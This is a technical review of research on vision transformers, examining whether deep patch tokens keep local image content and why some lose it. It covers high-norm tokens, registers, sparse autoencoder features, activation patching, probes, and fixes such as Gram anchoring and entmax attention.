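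GAP models spread class information widely too. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applied the head to each cell of the final grid in Swin and MaxViT, two newer classifiers that use attention. With a linear head,

$$f\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(z_i),$$

so the scores for the whole image are exactly the average of the scores for the cells. The correct class came first in 75–77% of the cells on the object. In about 90% of images, it also came first in at least one background cell. Hiding the object reduced that to 36–38%, so much of the background's class information had come from the object. Yet about a quarter of the object's own cells still favoured another class, which leaves these models short of one shared summary.

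The clearest later evidence for a change near the end of the network comes from CLIP. *SCLIP* (2023) describes CLIP's patch features as similar across locations and says they tend to share information about the whole image. *ResCLIP* (2024) finds that attention in earlier layers still picks out the right regions, and uses that attention to repair the last block. According to *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026), many methods now improve segmentation without retraining by changing only the last block, so that each patch attends to itself and to similar patches. These repairs could hardly work if the tokens entering that block had already lost their local content.

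The pattern doesn't extend to every kind of training. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) compared classifiers that read the class token with ones that read the average of the patch tokens, using a benchmark of bird species. For a supervised ViT, the two were about equally accurate. For the self-supervised DINOv2, accuracy was 89.49% with the class token and 68.55% with the patch average. If each of DINOv2's patch tokens held the same summary as its class token, their average would hold it too, and the two classifiers would be about equally accurate.

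## Do deep patch tokens carry information about other parts of the image?

Deep patch tokens carry information about other parts of the image, and a model's answer can depend on it. But when researchers reviewed features in a CLIP model by hand, most of the features still responded to the region where they appeared, even in late layers.

Linear probes can't show where a token's information came from or whether the model uses it. Tracing a feature back to the patches that produced it gives stronger evidence, as does changing the image or the tokens and observing the effect.

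### Tracing a feature back to the image

Han and colleagues, who found the "Despair" feature, trained a separate SAE on each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers. Each SAE learned from 500 million ImageNet patches. For a feature $k$ that is active in an image $I$, their method, CaFE, gives every input patch $p$ a score

$$A(p \mid z_k, I),$$

which estimates how much that patch contributed to the activation $z_k$. The map of these scores is the feature's effective receptive field in that one image. Raghu and colleagues' receptive fields, by contrast, were averages over many images.

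The scores come from AttnLRP, an attribution method that starts with the feature's activation and splits it among the numbers that fed into it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. It then repeats the split layer by layer down to the image. If 70% of an activation on the floor token came through attention to the pill tokens, those tokens would get about 70% of the credit, which would be split again in the layer below.

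To check the scores, the team started with a blank image and pasted in patches from the original, highest score first. If the scores are right, the feature's activation should return after only a few patches. For comparison, they also added patches in order of the feature's activation at each one, which is how people usually read an SAE heatmap. Adding patches in order of attribution score restored the activation faster across the layers. AttnLRP also did better than three other attribution methods, including plain gradients.

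Attribution gave a modest improvement even for local features. We would expect a small gain if these features depend mostly on the patches where they are active or on nearby ones.

Because this test changes the image itself, it gives causal evidence that the chosen patches are *sufficient* to activate a feature. But the results are averages over many features and images, so they don't confirm any single map, such as the one for "Despair". A mostly blank image is also unlike the model's training images, so the feature may respond to it differently.

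### How common are non-local features?

Han and colleagues then looked at the first 100 SAE features in each layer. They marked a feature as non-local if the patches where it was most active didn't match the patches that attribution picked out.

Before layer 9, the few non-local features among those reviewed were active only on the class token, not on patch tokens. Their number rose sharply in later layers and peaked at layer 22, where about 14% of the reviewed features were non-local and the rest were active roughly where their evidence was.

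These percentages count features, not tokens. Non-local features could affect much more than 14% of a heatmap if even a few of them are active on many tokens, or much less if they are rarely active. The count at layer 22 may also include some class-token features.

A feature can also pass this review even if it depends on other patches. For example, a reviewer could reasonably call the "face" feature on a cheek local because all its evidence is on the same face. The review therefore measures how often the evidence is clearly somewhere else, but reveals little about mixing between neighbouring patches.

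The sample is also small. Even if the 100 features at layer 22 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 22%, and they probably weren't random. Matryoshka SAEs, the kind used here, learn nested sets of features, and the lowest-numbered features usually belong to the smallest set and capture the most common patterns. "Despair" is feature 6,824, far outside the first 100, so the rate among rarer features could be quite different.

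The labels were also subjective. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and call for automatic criteria. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) studies the same distinction in CLIP, sorting SAE features by whether they encode localised information or broader context, separately from the concept they represent.

### Features with no place of their own

Many of the non-local features in late layers represented abstract or composite concepts. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) examined some of them more closely in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, using the same CLIP model. One feature in layer 22, which they named "Three", was most active at patches that seemed arbitrary. Attribution traced its activation to three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the numeral 3 on a ball in a third.

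A single patch can't show that a scene contains three things, so this feature must describe more than the patch where it appears. The numeral is an exception, since it might fit inside one patch.

Unlike "Three", the layer 20 feature "Knight Armor" describes something that has a location in the image. Attribution pointed to the armour's metal surfaces and patterns, but the patches where the feature was most active did not make its meaning clear. A heatmap of the feature could therefore mislead someone about where the armour is.

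These studies don't explain why the model stores such information in patch tokens when it has a class token. Some of these may be high-norm tokens, which often occur on plain background and hold global information. The floor in the "Despair" photograph would fit this explanation, but Han and colleagues didn't measure the norm of its token.

### How far to trust the attribution

All of these maps can change with the attribution method. One reason is that AttnLRP gives each token a separate score for every channel (each number in its vector), and these scores have to be combined to get one score per patch.

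Kim and colleagues use a two-channel example to show how much this choice can matter. Suppose one source has scores of 1 and −1, and another has 0.4 and 0.4. Adding the scores gives 0 and 0.8, so the second source looks more important. Adding their absolute values gives 2 and 0.8, so the first source looks more important. For ViTs, the team uses the length of the vector of scores, which gives 1.41 and 0.57 here and also favours the first source.

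The 2026 paper is also more cautious about causes. It changes what CaFE stands for, from "Causal Feature Explanation" in 2025 to "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation", and says that it doesn't claim formal causal identification. It repeats the insertion tests, where attribution again "generally" did better than activation, but gives no new estimate of how many features are non-local. Its detailed benchmark numbers come from convolutional networks and another attribution method, so they don't show how accurate the maps are for CLIP. For ResNet-50, for instance, the highest-scoring point fell on the target object in 95% of 752 images.

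The "Despair" map is good evidence that the pills contributed, but a direct test would be to cover the pills and see whether the feature disappears from the floor. Researchers have done a similar test on another model.

### "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2, with about eight features active per token. Some are "Elsewhere" features. For example, one is active around a rabbit but not on it, and only when the rabbit is present.

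The team tested this with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and measures the effect. Let $f$ be the feature's activation, $x$ the image, and $m$ a random mask with $m_i = 1$ if patch $i$ is visible. The score for patch $i$ is

$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\big],$$

the average activation over all the masked images in which that patch is visible. Suppose that each patch is visible half the time, and that a feature has an activation of 1 when one particular patch of the rabbit is visible and 0 otherwise. That patch would score 1 and every other patch 0.5.

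Fel and colleagues used 8,000 masked images for each map. The most important region was consistently the animal, even though the feature was active elsewhere. This is stronger evidence than attribution alone because they removed parts of the image and reran the model.

They describe the meaning of such a feature as "not the object, but the object exists". The first half is true of the token's own patch. Replacing that patch with part of the rabbit should switch the feature off there, so the token's own content still matters. RISE would probably miss this dependence, because a patch of grass still doesn't show the rabbit when it is hidden. "Elsewhere" features therefore seem to combine local and global information, rather than simply detecting the rabbit in the wrong place.

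#### Do these features help with classification?

The masking test shows what activates an "Elsewhere" feature. Whether the feature then helps to classify the image is a separate question, which Fel and colleagues approached through a linear classifier trained on DINOv2's tokens. If $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, $d_k$ its direction in the token, and $w_c$ the classifier's weights for class $c$, then the feature's importance for that class is

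$$\phi_{k,c} = \mathbb{E}[z_k]\,(d_k \cdot w_c).$$

A feature's importance to a class is its average activation multiplied by how strongly its direction raises the class score. For many ImageNet classes, an "Elsewhere" feature was among the three most important.

Because the classifier is linear, removing the feature from the SAE's reconstruction of the tokens would change the average class score by exactly this amount. The number doesn't measure how many images the classifier would then get wrong, since other features might already provide enough evidence for the class. A linear classifier added after training can also use information that DINOv2 itself never used for anything similar.

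Averaging over tokens also favours features that cover a large area. Suppose an object fills 20% of the image. A feature with an activation of 2 on the object averages 0.4, while an "Elsewhere" feature with an activation of 1 on everything else averages 0.8. If both directions raise the class score equally, the "Elsewhere" feature is twice as important. This is a fair description of a classifier that averages the patch tokens, but it doesn't mean that a single background token holds stronger evidence than a token on the object.

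Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading evidence this way could help when something partly hides the object. That's plausible, though the masking maps don't test it.

The same model also has many features tied to particular places. The 50 features most important for segmentation were all active along the edges of objects or regions. Which kind of feature matters most therefore depends on the task, and one token can contribute to both kinds.

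### Moving a token from one image to another

Masking changes the image, so it affects every layer. To find out what a token contributes at one particular layer, researchers use activation patching. ("Patching" here means replacing activations and is unrelated to image patches.) They run the model on two images and save the tokens. Then they run it on one of the images again, but replace a chosen token at a chosen layer with the saved token from the other image. If the answer moves towards the other image's answer, the inserted token must have carried something that the rest of the model uses.

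*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) gives a common way to measure the effect. Take the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers, and call it $LD$. For a clean image, a changed image, and the changed image with something from the clean run put in,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patch}} - LD_{\text{corr}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corr}}}.$$

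If the difference is 4 for the clean image, −4 for the changed one and 2 after the replacement, recovery is 0.75. A value of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

### A token that changes the count

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) used this method on a ViT-B/32 they had trained to count. Each image contained one to ten black shapes, either squares that filled one patch or rectangles that filled three. The shapes lined up with the patch grid, so every patch was completely black or empty. The model counted perfectly on training and test images.

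In the main example, one image shows a square, A, and a rectangle, B. The other image is the same, but with B removed. The model correctly answers 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Huang and Chang then moved tokens between the two runs:

| What they moved | Into which image | Change in the answer | Where this worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One-object image | 1 to 2 | Early layers only |
| The empty space where B had been | Two-object image | 2 to 1 | Early layers only |
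| A, from the two-object image | One-object image | 1 to 2 | Middle layers |
| A, from the one-object image | Two-object image | 2 to 1 | Middle layers |
| Class token | Either image | Follows the image it came from | Final layers only |

The results for A matter most because A is the same black square in the same place in both images. Any difference between A's tokens in the two images must therefore have come from other tokens, and replacing one with the other changed the model's answer.

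The results for B fit with this. In early layers, adding B's tokens had an effect like adding the object itself. By the middle layers, adding them no longer changed the answer, but replacing A's token did. At that point, the model's answer depended more on the information about B in A's token than on the information at B's own location.

A's token probably didn't hold an exact count. Huang and Chang compared an image of a rectangle and two squares with a version containing only the rectangle. Moving the rectangle's tokens from the three-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2 in the eighth and ninth layers, but never to 3. Moving one square's tokens as well didn't produce 3 either. When the second version instead had both squares but no rectangle, moving the two squares' tokens changed the answer from 2 to 3.

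With four objects, moving the rectangle and one square raised the answer from 1 to 3 for two layers. The answer then dropped to 2 and returned to 1. Moving the rectangle and any two squares never restored the full count of 4.

Huang and Chang conclude that the count in these middle-layer tokens is inaccurate. Another explanation, compatible with theirs, is that the tokens they did not change, including those on empty background, still carried information from the original image and shifted the answer back toward the original count.

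The same general pattern appeared in 20 pairs of images. But the evidence comes from one trained model, and counting almost forces a model to combine information from different places. A ViT trained to recognise textures might need to do this much less. The experiment does, however, rule out the patch's own content and position as explanations, which is hard to do with photographs.

### Data points in a chart

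*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on three larger models, LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3. Each uses a ViT to encode an image and a language model to answer written questions about it. The questions were about simple scatter plots: how many points there are, where a given point is, how far apart two points are, which point is highest or lowest, and where the average lies.

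The team took pairs of plots that differed only in their data points. At one layer of the image encoder, they replaced the tokens covering the points with those from the other plot, then checked whether the model gave the other plot's answer.

At layer 0, replacing these tokens worked every time, for all five tasks and all three models. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that it had to work. No attention has happened yet, so replacing the tokens is the same as replacing the points in the image.

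Deeper in the encoder, the tokens covering the data points had less influence relative to the full set of tokens, while the influence of all the other tokens stayed about the same or grew. Those other tokens cover axes, labels and white space, which are the same in both plots, so replacing them alone could produce the other plot's answer only if they held information about the data points.

Replacing the whole layer worked better than replacing either group of tokens alone. Tartaglini and colleagues take this to mean that the models need information from both groups, but the result could also be partly a side effect of the method. After a partial replacement, the point tokens come from one plot, while the background tokens still hold traces of the other. The language model then receives a combination that no real image would produce, which may make it fail.

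Two details make the results harder to interpret. The "other" tokens include the class token, where there is one, so not all of their influence comes from patches. LLaMA-3.2 also sends the outputs of several encoder layers to its language model, starting with the fourth. Replacing tokens in a late layer leaves the earlier outputs unchanged, so part of the original plot still reaches the language model. Replacing the whole layer has the same problem, so using it as a comparison helps. The other two models send only the final layer's output and show the same general trend.

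The language model seemed to use the image better when the encoder kept information more local. Of the three models, InternVL3 had the most localised information and was also the best at reading off coordinates. This is at most suggestive, because there are only three models and they differ in many other ways.

### Why information in a token can go unused

Both studies also trained linear probes, and both found information that the probes could read but the model didn't seem to use.

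In the final layers of the counting model, probes could read the number of objects from a single object token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing object tokens in those layers had no effect on the answer. Replacing them after the last block couldn't affect it, because the classifier receives only the class token. In the layers just before that, patch tokens can still affect the class token through attention. Huang and Chang suggest that attention has stopped transferring the count to the class token by then, though they call this explanation preliminary.

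The class token showed the same mismatch earlier in the network. By the middle layers, probes could decode the count from it with about 90% accuracy, but replacing it changed the answer only in the final layers. This may be because later attention steps keep adding information from the patch tokens, which would cancel the effect of an earlier replacement.

Conversely, the middle-layer object tokens that changed the answer gave fairly poor probe results. A token might hold only part of the count, or hold it in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

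More generally, a probe and a model can read different directions in the same vector. Suppose that a token stores the count along a direction $a$, and that later layers use the token only through $w \cdot z$, where $w$ is at right angles to $a$. Then for any change $\delta$,

$$w \cdot (z + \delta a) = w \cdot z.$$

A probe that reads along $a$ could recover the count perfectly, but changing the count would not affect anything later in the model.

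Replacing one token at a time reveals less when a model spreads its information across more tokens, so a failed replacement does not prove that the information is unused. For example, if a classifier averages 50 tokens that all contain the same evidence, replacing one gives a recovery of only 2%, even though the classifier uses every token equally. Replacing all 50 gives a recovery of 100%.

In the chart study, probes read the points' coordinates from the image encoder with 100% accuracy in all three models. But when LLaMA-3.2 had to list the coordinates, its accuracy fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on the most crowded ones. LLaVA-OneVision never exceeded 60%. (Newer models have largely solved this task, and GPT-5 answered all of the position questions correctly.) LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision did much better on most tasks when given the correct coordinates as text, so a large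 part of the problem was getting the coordinates out of the image tokens.

The probes' task was easier than the language models'. Each LLaMA-3.2 probe was trained only to predict coordinates, and it received all 1,601 image tokens at once, about two million numbers. Its perfect score therefore doesn't show that each point's coordinates were in the token at that point. The same limitation applies to image reconstructions that draw on every token.

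## Which models and tokens lose their local content, and why?

Local content can disappear from a few patch tokens or fade from nearly all of them. In many large ViTs, and some small ones, a few tokens on plain background store information about the whole image instead of their own location. During very long self-supervised training, almost every patch token can become more similar to the class token. Adding register tokens removes most of the background tokens that store global information, but it doesn't stop patch tokens from growing more similar to the class token. Experiments support several proposed causes in particular models, but none explains every case.

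### A few tokens taken over

Darcet and colleagues found that some patch tokens lose their local content in the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers. These tokens have an unusually high norm (vector length). Most of the model's final patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. The high-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15. They appeared only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. Most were on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

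High-norm tokens did worse than ordinary tokens when a linear probe had to predict their exact grid cell, as they had in the team's pixel test. The probe was right for 22.8% of high-norm tokens, compared with 41.7% of ordinary ones. High-norm tokens did better when the task was to classify the whole image. On a benchmark of bird species, a classifier that read one high-norm token per image was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 18.6% for one ordinary token. On ImageNet, the gap was much smaller, at 69.0% against 65.8%. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the model learns to recognise patches with little useful information and reuses their tokens to store and process global information.

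If so, giving the model other places to store this information should free the patch tokens from storing it. The team added registers, extra tokens that start from a learned value and that the model discards at the output. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared in DINOv2, DeiT III and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts in DINOv2, though the team chose to use four.

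On the segmentation benchmark ADE20K, registers raised DINOv2 from 46.6 to 47.9 mIoU and barely changed DeiT III and OpenCLIP. A small gain makes sense if only about 2% of tokens had the problem. Registers had a larger effect on LOST, which finds objects from patch features without labels. Its score on one benchmark rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT III, but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP.

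Models with registers still concentrate attention on a few tokens. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), this concentration moves from background patches to the registers.

### Which models have high-norm tokens?

Size alone doesn't determine whether a model has high-norm tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in small versions of DeiT III and OpenCLIP, and the Base version of OpenCLIP was affected at least as much as the Huge version. The original DINO and the Small and Base versions of DINOv2 had none.

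The team repeated the probes on four models, treating the 2% of tokens with the highest norms as the high-norm group. Each cell gives the result for ordinary tokens first and for this group second:

| Model | Exact position | Pixel error | Image class |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, Base | 6.8% / 8.2% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| DeiT III, Medium | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
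| DINOv2, Small | 28.1% / 19.2% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |

DINOv2 Small works as a control because even the top 2% of its tokens by norm don't have unusual norms. The class was hardly easier to predict from those tokens than from others, but their pixel error was still higher. They weren't on plain patches, so their patches may have been harder to predict. In the other three models, the high-norm tokens tended to be on plain patches, which should be easier to predict, so their higher pixel error is better evidence that local content was lost.

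The measured loss of local content in high-norm tokens may still be larger than the real loss. The team trained its position and pixel probes on all tokens and then scored high-norm and ordinary tokens separately, so the probes learned mostly from ordinary tokens. High-norm tokens could keep some local content in a form that these probes can't decode.

The number of high-norm tokens researchers find also depends on the layer they measure. Baxevanakis and colleagues saw few in the final output of DINOv2 Large. Ma, Garg and Lucey, in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, measured one block earlier in the same type of model, because norms drop sharply in the last block. There, the high-norm tokens had an average norm of 523, compared with about 55 for the others.

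### What do high-norm tokens encode?

The classification results suggest that high-norm tokens hold global information, but two studies with sparse autoencoders give a less consistent picture.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim cut two overlapping crops from each image, offset by one patch across and one down, and ran CLIP models on both. The shared pixels were identical, yet the high-norm tokens often appeared on different patches. The team measured this by calculating how far the class token's attention had to move across the shared patches to turn one crop's map into the other's. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the attention on high-norm tokens moved 5.4 patches on average, and the attention on ordinary tokens moved 2.5. If high-norm tokens stayed in fixed grid cells, each would move about 1.4 patches relative to the picture. Which patch's token loses its local content therefore depends heavily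 on the patch's surroundings.

The team then sorted SAE features by how far their activation moved between the crops. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the features that moved far had a total activation of 83.5 on high-norm tokens and 1.7 on ordinary ones. The stable features had 10.4 on high-norm tokens and 31.5 on ordinary ones. Removing the stable features lowered ADE20K segmentation from 25.9 to 11.7 mIoU, while removing the others changed it only to 26.0.

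Ro and colleagues interpret the moving features as global and the stable ones as local. The segmentation result supports this for the stable features. But the link between moving features and high-norm tokens is partly circular, because any feature active mainly on high-norm tokens will move when those tokens do, whatever it encodes.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about DINOv2 in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*. They trained separate autoencoders on high-norm patch tokens and on registers. Features from the registers seemed to represent objects and other high-level concepts, while features from the high-norm tokens seemed to represent background and texture. Zeroing the five most active register features lowered the similarity between the original and changed representations by 48.17%, compared with only 0.31% for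 the high-norm tokens.

This doesn't overturn the earlier findings, because the published results come from one layer of DINOv2 Small, which doesn't have true high-norm tokens. The tokens studied were just the 2.37% with the highest norms. The labels are also questionable, since a vision-language model produced them by describing the patches where each feature was most active. If a token on a plain wall stores the image's class, this method will still label its feature "wall texture". A check using CLIP's representation space gave similar groupings but doesn't fully remove this concern.

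The register result also isn't very specific, because zeroing the five *least* active register features had almost the same effect (47.05%). When Varma and colleagues replaced whole registers with their average values, one replacement changed the similarity by about 0.01, but a second caused a drop of about 0.50. The model evidently needs most of its registers to work normally, but these results don't show which concepts the registers hold.

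### When nearly every token drifts

As a DINOv3 model with 6.7 billion parameters trained for more than a million iterations, its patch tokens became less useful for segmentation. High-norm tokens can't explain this decline, because the model had registers and the norms of its patch tokens stayed stable.

Classification from the class token improved throughout training, but segmentation from the patch tokens declined after about 200,000 iterations and eventually fell below its early level. At 200,000 iterations, a given patch token was similar mainly to tokens in related parts of the image. By 600,000, it was also similar to many tokens in unrelated parts. Over the same period, the patch tokens gradually became more similar to the class token.

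A simple model shows how this could harm segmentation without erasing anything. Suppose that each patch token is

$$z_i = u_i + s\,c,$$

where $u_i$ is its own content, $c$ is a part shared by the whole image and $s$ is the strength of the shared part. If all these vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between any two patch tokens is

$$\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

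It rises from 0.2 at $s = 0.5$ to 0.8 at $s = 2$, although every $u_i$ stays the same.

Suppose the image shows a dog on grass. From a grass token's own content, a linear segmentation head gives it a score of 1 for "grass" and 0 for "dog", but the shared part adds $s$ to every token's "dog" score. If $s$ is greater than 1, the head labels the grass as dog. The head could avoid this if the shared part used different directions from local evidence of a dog, but nothing guarantees that.

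Other self-supervised models show a similar decline. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (2025) found that performance on segmentation and similar tasks can get worse late in training, even when the training and test images come from the same dataset. It attributes the decline to patch features collapsing into fewer dimensions in MoCo v3 and to classes becoming harder to separate in DINO. *CODI* (2026) trained DINOv2 on ImageNet for 800 epochs and connects the decline to a small group of "representative patches" that receive much of the class token's attention, since segmentation needs the other patches to be meaningful too.

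### How Gram anchoring limits the drift

DINOv3's developers countered the drift with Gram anchoring, which compares the model with an earlier checkpoint of itself. Let the rows of $X$ be the current model's patch tokens for one image, each scaled to length 1, and let $X_G$ contain the earlier model's tokens for the same image. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert XX^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2.$$

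Each entry of $XX^\top$ is the cosine similarity between two patch tokens, and the loss sums the squared differences between the current model's entries and the earlier model's. If the similarity between a grass token and a dog token was 0.2 in the earlier model and is 0.7 now, their entry contributes $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so this one adds 0.5 to the loss.

The loss penalizes changes in the pattern of similarities between an image's patch tokens, so the model can still change what the tokens encode if that pattern stays close to the old one. For example, rotating all the tokens in the same way leaves every similarity unchanged. The loss doesn't include the class token, but it would still rise if every patch token moved towards the class token, because the patch tokens would become more alike.

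The developers turned on this loss only after a million iterations, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. With the model from iteration 200,000 as the reference, the ADE20K score rose from 50.3 to 53.6 mIoU. It reached 55.7 when the reference model processed images at twice the resolution and the developers then shrank its feature maps to the normal size. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 88.0%.

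Such a quick repair suggests that the network still had the ability to separate image regions. The result also depends on the reference, as Weng and colleagues found in smaller models. For DINOv3, a checkpoint from iteration 1,000,000 was a worse reference than one from 100,000 or 200,000 because its patch similarities had already degraded. The smaller DINOv3 models, which learned from the large one, didn't show the problem and didn't need Gram anchoring in their main training.

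Gram anchoring counteracts the drift but doesn't show what causes it. Patch tokens became more similar to the class token as segmentation performance declined, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other.

### Do patches read too much from the class token?

Ma and colleagues propose that patch tokens get global information directly from the class token, by attending to it and copying information from it. They first tested this on DINOv2 Large, using 100 photographs with outlined objects. They called a background token "rogue" if, in the last layer, the class token attended to it more than to any token on an object.

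The order of events fits their explanation. Rogue tokens began attending unusually strongly to the class token in blocks 13 to 15, where this attention peaked at 0.40. Their norms rose sharply only around block 17, and the class token's attention to them became prominent around blocks 18 to 20.

The team then limited how much attention any patch token could give to the class token in every block, and shared the excess among the patch tokens in proportion to their existing weights. Average norms before the last block changed as follows:

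| Highest attention allowed | Rogue tokens | Object tokens | Other background tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 523 | 57 | 54 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 55 | 53 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 55 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 53 | 50 |
| 0 | 124 | 51 | 49 |

Completely blocking this attention reduced the norms of rogue tokens by 76.3%. It also reduced the class token's attention to them by about 60%, although the intervention didn't change that attention directly. This is good causal evidence that attention to the class token helps produce high-norm tokens in this model.

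Something else also seems to contribute, since the remaining norm of 124 was still more than twice that of other tokens. Blocking the attention reduced the norms of rogue tokens by 88.9% in the largest DINOv2 model, almost to the ordinary level, but by only 18.0% in OpenCLIP Large.

#### The alignment bound

Ma and colleagues also proved that repeated reading can make patch tokens resemble the class token. They used a simplified network. With $z_i$ for a patch token, $g$ for the class token, $A_{ij}$ for the attention that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$ and $A_{ig}$ for the attention it gives to the class token, one layer computes

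$$g^{\ell+1} = 2g^\ell, \qquad z_i^{\ell+1} = z_i^\ell + \sum_j A_{ij}^\ell z_j^\ell + A_{ig}^\ell\, g^\ell.$$

Let $\rho_\ell$ be the largest distance between any patch token and the class token, divided by the norm of the class token. If every patch gives at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its attention to the class token in every layer, then

$$\rho_{\ell+1} \le \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho_\ell.$$

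The proof tracks each patch token's difference from the class token. Each layer keeps this difference and adds a weighted average of the other patches' differences. At most $1-\varepsilon$ of a patch token's attention goes to patches, so the largest difference grows by a factor of at most $2-\varepsilon$ per layer, while the class token's norm doubles. Dividing the largest difference by the class token's norm gives the bound.

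With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the relative distance shrinks by at least 20% per layer, so after 10 layers it is at most 11% of its starting value. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it is only guaranteed to be at most 74% of its starting value after 12 layers.

The bound relies on strong assumptions: the network has no feed-forward steps, normalisation or learned projections, and the class token keeps its direction whatever the patches contain. It also applies to all patch tokens, so it describes a general drift like DINOv3's better than a change confined to a few tokens. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why particular patches become rogue or why their norms grow.

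#### Other possible sources of high norms

Token norms may grow partly in the feed-forward steps. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) describes earlier work in which a small set of "register neurons" could cause high-norm tokens to appear. Moving these neurons' activations into an extra, untrained token had a similar effect to adding trained registers. This is compatible with Ma and colleagues' findings, since a token could first receive information from the class token and then grow in norm when these neurons respond to that information.

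High-norm tokens can occur in models without a class token. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in Swin and PVT, two families of vision transformers that classify from the average of their final patch tokens. But these tokens may be a different phenomenon, because in one PVT model a probe could identify the position of every high-norm token, the opposite of what happens in DINOv2's largest model.

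Blocking the class-token route also improved tasks that depend on patch tokens. In one test, OpenCLIP labeled each patch with the class name whose text vector was most similar to the patch's token. On the segmentation benchmark Pascal VOC 2012, blocking the route without retraining raised mIoU from 33.4 to 40.5, even though the norms of rogue tokens hardly fell. The improvement therefore probably came partly from cleaner ordinary tokens. Fine-tuning the model while discouraging extreme attention to the class token raised the score further, to 45.1.

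All these repairs start from a trained model. Ma and colleagues haven't tested whether closing the route from the beginning of training would prevent the problem.

### Does attention spread too widely?

*Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (Su, 2026) attributes the loss of local content to attention as a whole. Su calls the problem "semantic diffusion" and describes it as a training shortcut in which the model spreads class information across patch tokens, even where it doesn't match the patch, because this helps represent the whole image. High-norm tokens would then be a symptom of this diffusion.

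Softmax makes this easy because it never gives a token zero weight. Su replaced it with entmax-1.5, which can. For attention scores $s_j$, the weights are

$$A_j = \left[\frac{s_j - \tau}{2}\right]_+^2,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero and $\tau$ is the value that makes the weights sum to one. Suppose that one of 197 tokens has a score of 3 and all the others have a score of 0. Softmax gives the high-scoring token 9% of the attention and spreads 91% over the rest. Entmax-1.5 gives it all the attention, with $\tau = 1$.

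Su trained a small DINO model, ViT-S/16, for 200 epochs on ImageNet and compared entmax with two other remedies. The segmentation scores are in mIoU:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | VOC | ADE20K | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.50% | 42.80 | 19.85 | 36.79 |
| Four registers | 70.03% | 44.34 | 19.52 | 36.00 |
| Separate class and patch weights | 70.04% | 46.22 | 20.51 | 36.45 |
| Entmax-1.5 | 70.06% | 48.78 | 21.97 | 37.87 |

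Entmax had the best segmentation score on all three benchmarks but made little difference to depth estimation. Registers helped on only one of the segmentation benchmarks, which fits the finding that the original DINO has no high-norm tokens for registers to replace.

The experiment doesn't show which connections caused the harm, because entmax changes attention between patches as well as attention to the class token. Su also tested only one small model and didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

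### Separate weights for class and patch tokens

A standard ViT uses the same weights for class and patch tokens, even though they serve different purposes. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues, 2026) argues that this creates friction between global and local features. The models already seem to compensate for this, since the normalisation before attention separates the two types of token.

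The team made this separation easier by giving the two types of token their own normalisation parameters in every block. In DINOv2 Large, the average segmentation score over three benchmarks rose from 64.5 to 65.6 mIoU. Also using separate query, key and value projections in the first third of the blocks raised it to 66.6, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.2%. These projections gave no clear benefit when the token types shared normalisation parameters. In a related test, separating all the weights in the second half of the blocks didn't help either.

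The baseline for these tests already included learned attention biases, an alternative to registers for preventing high-norm tokens. The method also improved models with registers, raising mIoU on ADE20K from 45.6 to 47.5. So it still helped models that already had a way to prevent high-norm tokens.

Class and patch tokens still attend to each other in this design, so patch tokens can improve without being blocked from attending to the class token. Separate projections could make that attention more selective, but the segmentation scores alone aren't enough to show this.

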